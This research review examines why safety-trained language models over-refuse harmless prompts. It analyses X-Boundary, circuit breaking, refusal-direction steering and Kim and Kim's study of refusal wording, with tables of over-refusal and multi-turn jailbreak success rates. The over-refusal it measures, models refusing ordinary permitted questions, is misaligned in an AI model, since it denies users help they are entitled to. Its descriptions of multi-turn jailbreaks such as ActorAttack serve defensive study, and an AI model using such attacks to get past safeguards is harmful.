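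*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also attributes over-refusal to models' failure to distinguish internally between the harmless prompts they refuse and malicious ones. In the trained Llama 2 model from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, the representations of Koala questions it refused were closer to those of the refusal triggers than the representations of questions it answered were.

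Lu and colleagues took representations from the tenth layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. Some borderline-harmless points lie among the harmful ones after training with SFT, DPO, gradient ascent or circuit breaking, but the two groups are clearly separated after training with X-Boundary.

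Such plots are weak evidence of how far apart the groups are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that strongly and very weakly separated data can produce exactly the same plot, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE result unchanged. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 4 between points in different groups. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104, so points in different groups are now only about 1.5% further apart than points in the same group, but the plot can still show two distinct clusters. Plots can also hide real clusters. In one of the paper's demonstrations, adding a single point to data with two clear clusters made the clusters disappear from the plot.

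Even an accurate plot wouldn't show that overlap causes refusals. X-Boundary trains the tenth layer directly, so separation there mainly shows that the training worked as designed. Also, each point represents a question together with its answer, but a model usually starts to refuse in its first few words, before most of the answer exists.

Lu and colleagues also measured angles between the full representations, which avoids the problems of t-SNE. Adding borderline-harmless data kept the representations of helpful answers to OR-Bench questions closer to their original directions, and X-Boundary's extra loss kept them closer still. The extra loss also increased the angle between these answers and refusals of the same questions. This fits the overlap explanation, but the training optimises something close to these angles, so the over-refusal tests are more important evidence.

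Over-refusal may not require overlap at all. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes experiments that steer a model by pushing its representations in a chosen direction. Pushing in one direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing in another made them refuse, usually without changing their internal judgement of harm. According to the paper's online summary, a model can judge a request harmless internally and still refuse it. (*HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the two directions to make models safer.)

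Training on attack dialogues could therefore strengthen refusal without making the model represent harmless questions as harmful. To check, a tester could measure both the refusal direction and the harmfulness direction on questions that a model started refusing after training. If only the refusal measure had risen, overlap between harmful and harmless content would not explain those refusals well.

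### How X-Boundary works

X-Boundary adds a third loss to the two used in circuit breaking. As before, h(x) is a text's representation in the model under training and h₀(x) is the one in the frozen original. Lu and colleagues calculate each loss on its own set of examples:

1. The **erase loss** is circuit breaking's term for harmful texts, max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))), averaged over harmful questions with harmful answers.
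2. The **retain loss** is circuit breaking's term for texts to preserve, ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖, averaged over ordinary conversations, borderline-harmless questions with helpful answers, and refusals of harmful requests.
3. The **separate loss** uses pairs, each containing a refusal of a harmful request, x_r, and a borderline-harmless question with its helpful answer, x_b. It is the average of max(0, cos(h(x_r), h₀(x_b))), and it turns the refusal away from the harmless answer.

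If one pair has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and another has −0.1, the first adds 0.6 to the sum and the second adds nothing, because max(0, −0.1) is 0. The separate loss is the average over the two pairs, which is 0.3. Training pushes the first pair from 53° apart towards 90°, but doesn't push the second, which is already 96° apart.

Lu and colleagues try to separate harmless answers from harmful ones by separating harmless answers from refusals. They reason that the erase and retain losses together turn most harmful representations into refusal representations, so moving refusals away from harmless answers should also move the altered harmful representations away.

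The harmless side of each pair comes from the frozen copy, so the separate loss only moves the refusal. This partly conflicts with the retain loss, which tries to keep refusals in place, so the result depends on how the losses are weighted. The total loss is

c_r × retain loss + c_e × erase loss + c_s × separate loss

At step t, the weights are

c_r = α × t/β

c_e = c_s = α × (1 − t/β)

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, α is 10, β is 300 and training lasts 180 steps. The erase and separate losses each start with a weight of almost 10, which falls to 7 at step 90, 5 at step 150 and 4 at the end. The retain loss starts with a weight of almost 0, which rises to 3, 5 and 6 at the same points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, β is 600, so the retain loss ends with a weight of only 3, compared with 7 for each of the others. The losses have different scales, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a larger influence.

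### What the separate loss adds

Adding borderline-harmless questions to circuit breaking undid about half of the rise in over-refusal. The next table shows the effect of also adding the separate loss. All figures are percentages.

| Model | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals | ASR, ActorAttack | ASR, RedQueen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 18.0 → 10.4 | 28.3 → 16.7 | 6.3 → 5.3 | 25.0 → 15.0 | 15.5 → 17.5 | 7.0 → 7.5 |
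| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.0 → 8.4 | 18.0 → 14.0 | 11.7 → 8.0 | 35.3 → 28.7 | 15.0 → 16.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 35.6 → 19.2 | 25.7 → 23.3 | 12.7 → 10.3 | 38.7 → 26.3 | 13.5 → 16.0 | 30.0 → 13.5 |

Refusals fell in all 12 comparisons. If OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest each had about 300 prompts, which is consistent with most of the percentages, six of the decreases exceed their margins of error. These six include all three decreases on XSTest, which is hand-written, so the benefit is not limited to machine-written questions like those in the training data.

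ActorAttack became slightly more successful on every model. Each increase is within the margin of error, but increases on all three suggest that the separate loss may slightly weaken protection. On Mistral, however, the separate loss reversed most of the increase in RedQueen's success rate that followed the addition of borderline-harmless questions.

The final results for the four chat models are below, with over-refusal averaged across the four tests.

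| Model | ASR under ActorAttack, before and after X-Boundary (%) | Over-refusal, original (%) | Over-refusal, circuit breaking (%) | Over-refusal, X-Boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5 → 16.5 | 9.4 | 34.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 76.0 → 17.5 | 8.2 | 31.1 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 70.0 → 16.0 | 12.1 | 45.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Chat | 71.5 → 25.0 | 4.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 |

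X-Boundary protected the models almost as well as circuit breaking and avoided 77% to 93% of the rise in over-refusal. General ability scores barely changed. On the 14B model, average over-refusal was about the same as after DPO (7.9%), but ActorAttack succeeded less than half as often (25% versus 54.5%). In an outside test with another set of multi-turn attacks, *MultiBreak* (2026), X-Boundary reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 62% to 18%.

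However, the models still refused more harmless prompts than before training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 28.67% of PHTest's harmless prompts, up from 13.67%, and refusals on this test at least doubled for the other three models too. The borderline-harmless questions used in training were single messages, so they may not reduce refusals of harmless questions late in a conversation.

The results for reasoning models are harder to trust. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, X-Boundary lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 34%, while circuit breaking lowered it only to 77.5%. But the table lists the same over-refusal rates for this model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on all four tests (2.4%, 3%, 7.33% and 12%). Two different models are very unlikely to match on all four, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

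Lu and colleagues also show that X-Boundary turns dangerous reasoning into gibberish, which a separate set of rules can detect and replace with a refusal. If a harmless question produced gibberish, the answer would be as useless as a refusal, but a test that checks only for refusals could miss it.

The X-Boundary paper suggests that its method works better on reasoning models because it trains faster. In the paper's measurements on two chat models, training converged 26% and 18% sooner. However, the paper's mathematical argument for faster convergence contains an error. It treats the representations as lying in n clusters of radius Δ, bounds the variation between samples of size m by 24√(n/m), and then takes this bound to be less than 48Δ. But the proof assumes m ≤ n/(2Δ)², which makes 24√(n/m) at least 48Δ. The measurements may still be right, but this proof doesn't explain them.

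### How refusals are worded

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that the target answers in safety data are another cause of over-refusal. Most refusals in this data combine a refusal statement, such as an apology and "I can't help with that", with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim compared models trained on different combinations of these parts.

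The experiments used four base models with no previous chat training. Each was trained on 1,024 general examples from Alpaca and 256 harmful requests from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues. Only the answers to the harmful requests varied. The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models complied with. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while the XSTest and OKTest prompts are harmless. For the harmless prompts, evasive or partial answers do not count as compliance.

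| Model | Answers to harmful requests in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale that names the request | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Statement only | 5 | 1 | 56 | 53 |
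| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Statement and rationale | 1 | 0 | 49 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Rationale only | 4 | 6 | 75 | 77 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Rationale that names the request | 6 | 8 | 83 | 85 |

Removing the refusal statement made both models much more helpful on the harmless tests. A rationale that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than one that only mentioned "this kind of behaviour". Safety fell slightly, most clearly on MaliciousInstruct, where Mistral's compliance rose from 0% to 6% without the statement and to 8% with the more specific rationale. On four tests that include disguised harmful requests, average compliance was nearly the same with and without the statement.

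The repeated opening seems to matter more than its meaning. When Kim and Kim began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with a real refusal statement. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of a single standard one raised compliance from 39% to 55%. If almost every refusal in training starts the same way, the model can learn to produce that opening in response to a superficial feature of the question and then refuse.

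Another experiment tested this with the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version of the data, only the answers to requests containing one chosen word had a refusal statement. Compliance with harmless test questions containing that word was always lower than in the other versions. For "shoot", it fell from 88% to 72%. Most of the individual differences are uncertain because there were only 50 questions per word, but compliance was unlikely to drop for all five words by chance, which is good evidence that a refusal statement can become linked to a single word.

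*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* uses a judge that detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Anyone repeating these experiments should use a different kind of judge, because this one would miss many refusals that give only a rationale and count them as harmful answers.

### Whether the wording result applies to conversations

Kim and Kim trained their models on single requests, so their result may not extend to attack dialogues, though the same mechanism could operate there. If a standard apology appears only around the fifth turn of conversations on sensitive subjects, a model could link it to the subject or the turn number as easily as to the word "shoot". Removing or varying the apology might then reduce refusals of harmless questions late in a conversation.

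But the effect may be smaller than expected. Most of the multi-turn studies started with chat models, which already used standard refusal statements, and leaving those statements out of 1,680 dialogues might not stop the models from using them. Wording also can't explain all over-refusal, because circuit breaking sharply raised over-refusal on all four chat models without training them to write refusals.

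Specific rationales are also harder to write for conversations than for single requests, where the rationale can name the harmful act. The last message in an attack dialogue may look harmless on its own, so the rationale has to explain what harm the answers would enable together. A rationale that mentions only the last message could teach the model that an innocent question is dangerous.

Safety also needs a separate check. If a model explains why something is dangerous but doesn't clearly refuse, an attacker may have more room to continue, and a multi-turn attacker gets several more attempts. The tests of disguised requests don't measure this risk.

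A first experiment would not need fine-tuning, because Kim and Kim saw the same pattern from prompting alone. They put two example answers to harmful requests in the prompt of a base Llama model, and compliance on XSTest was 81% when the examples contained only rationales and 52% when they also contained refusal statements. A tester could put two short attack dialogues in the prompt, vary the refusals in the same way, and then ask harmless questions at the first and fifth turns. If the wording made a difference at the fifth turn, it would be worth rewriting the refusals in SafeMTData and repeating the fine-tuning.
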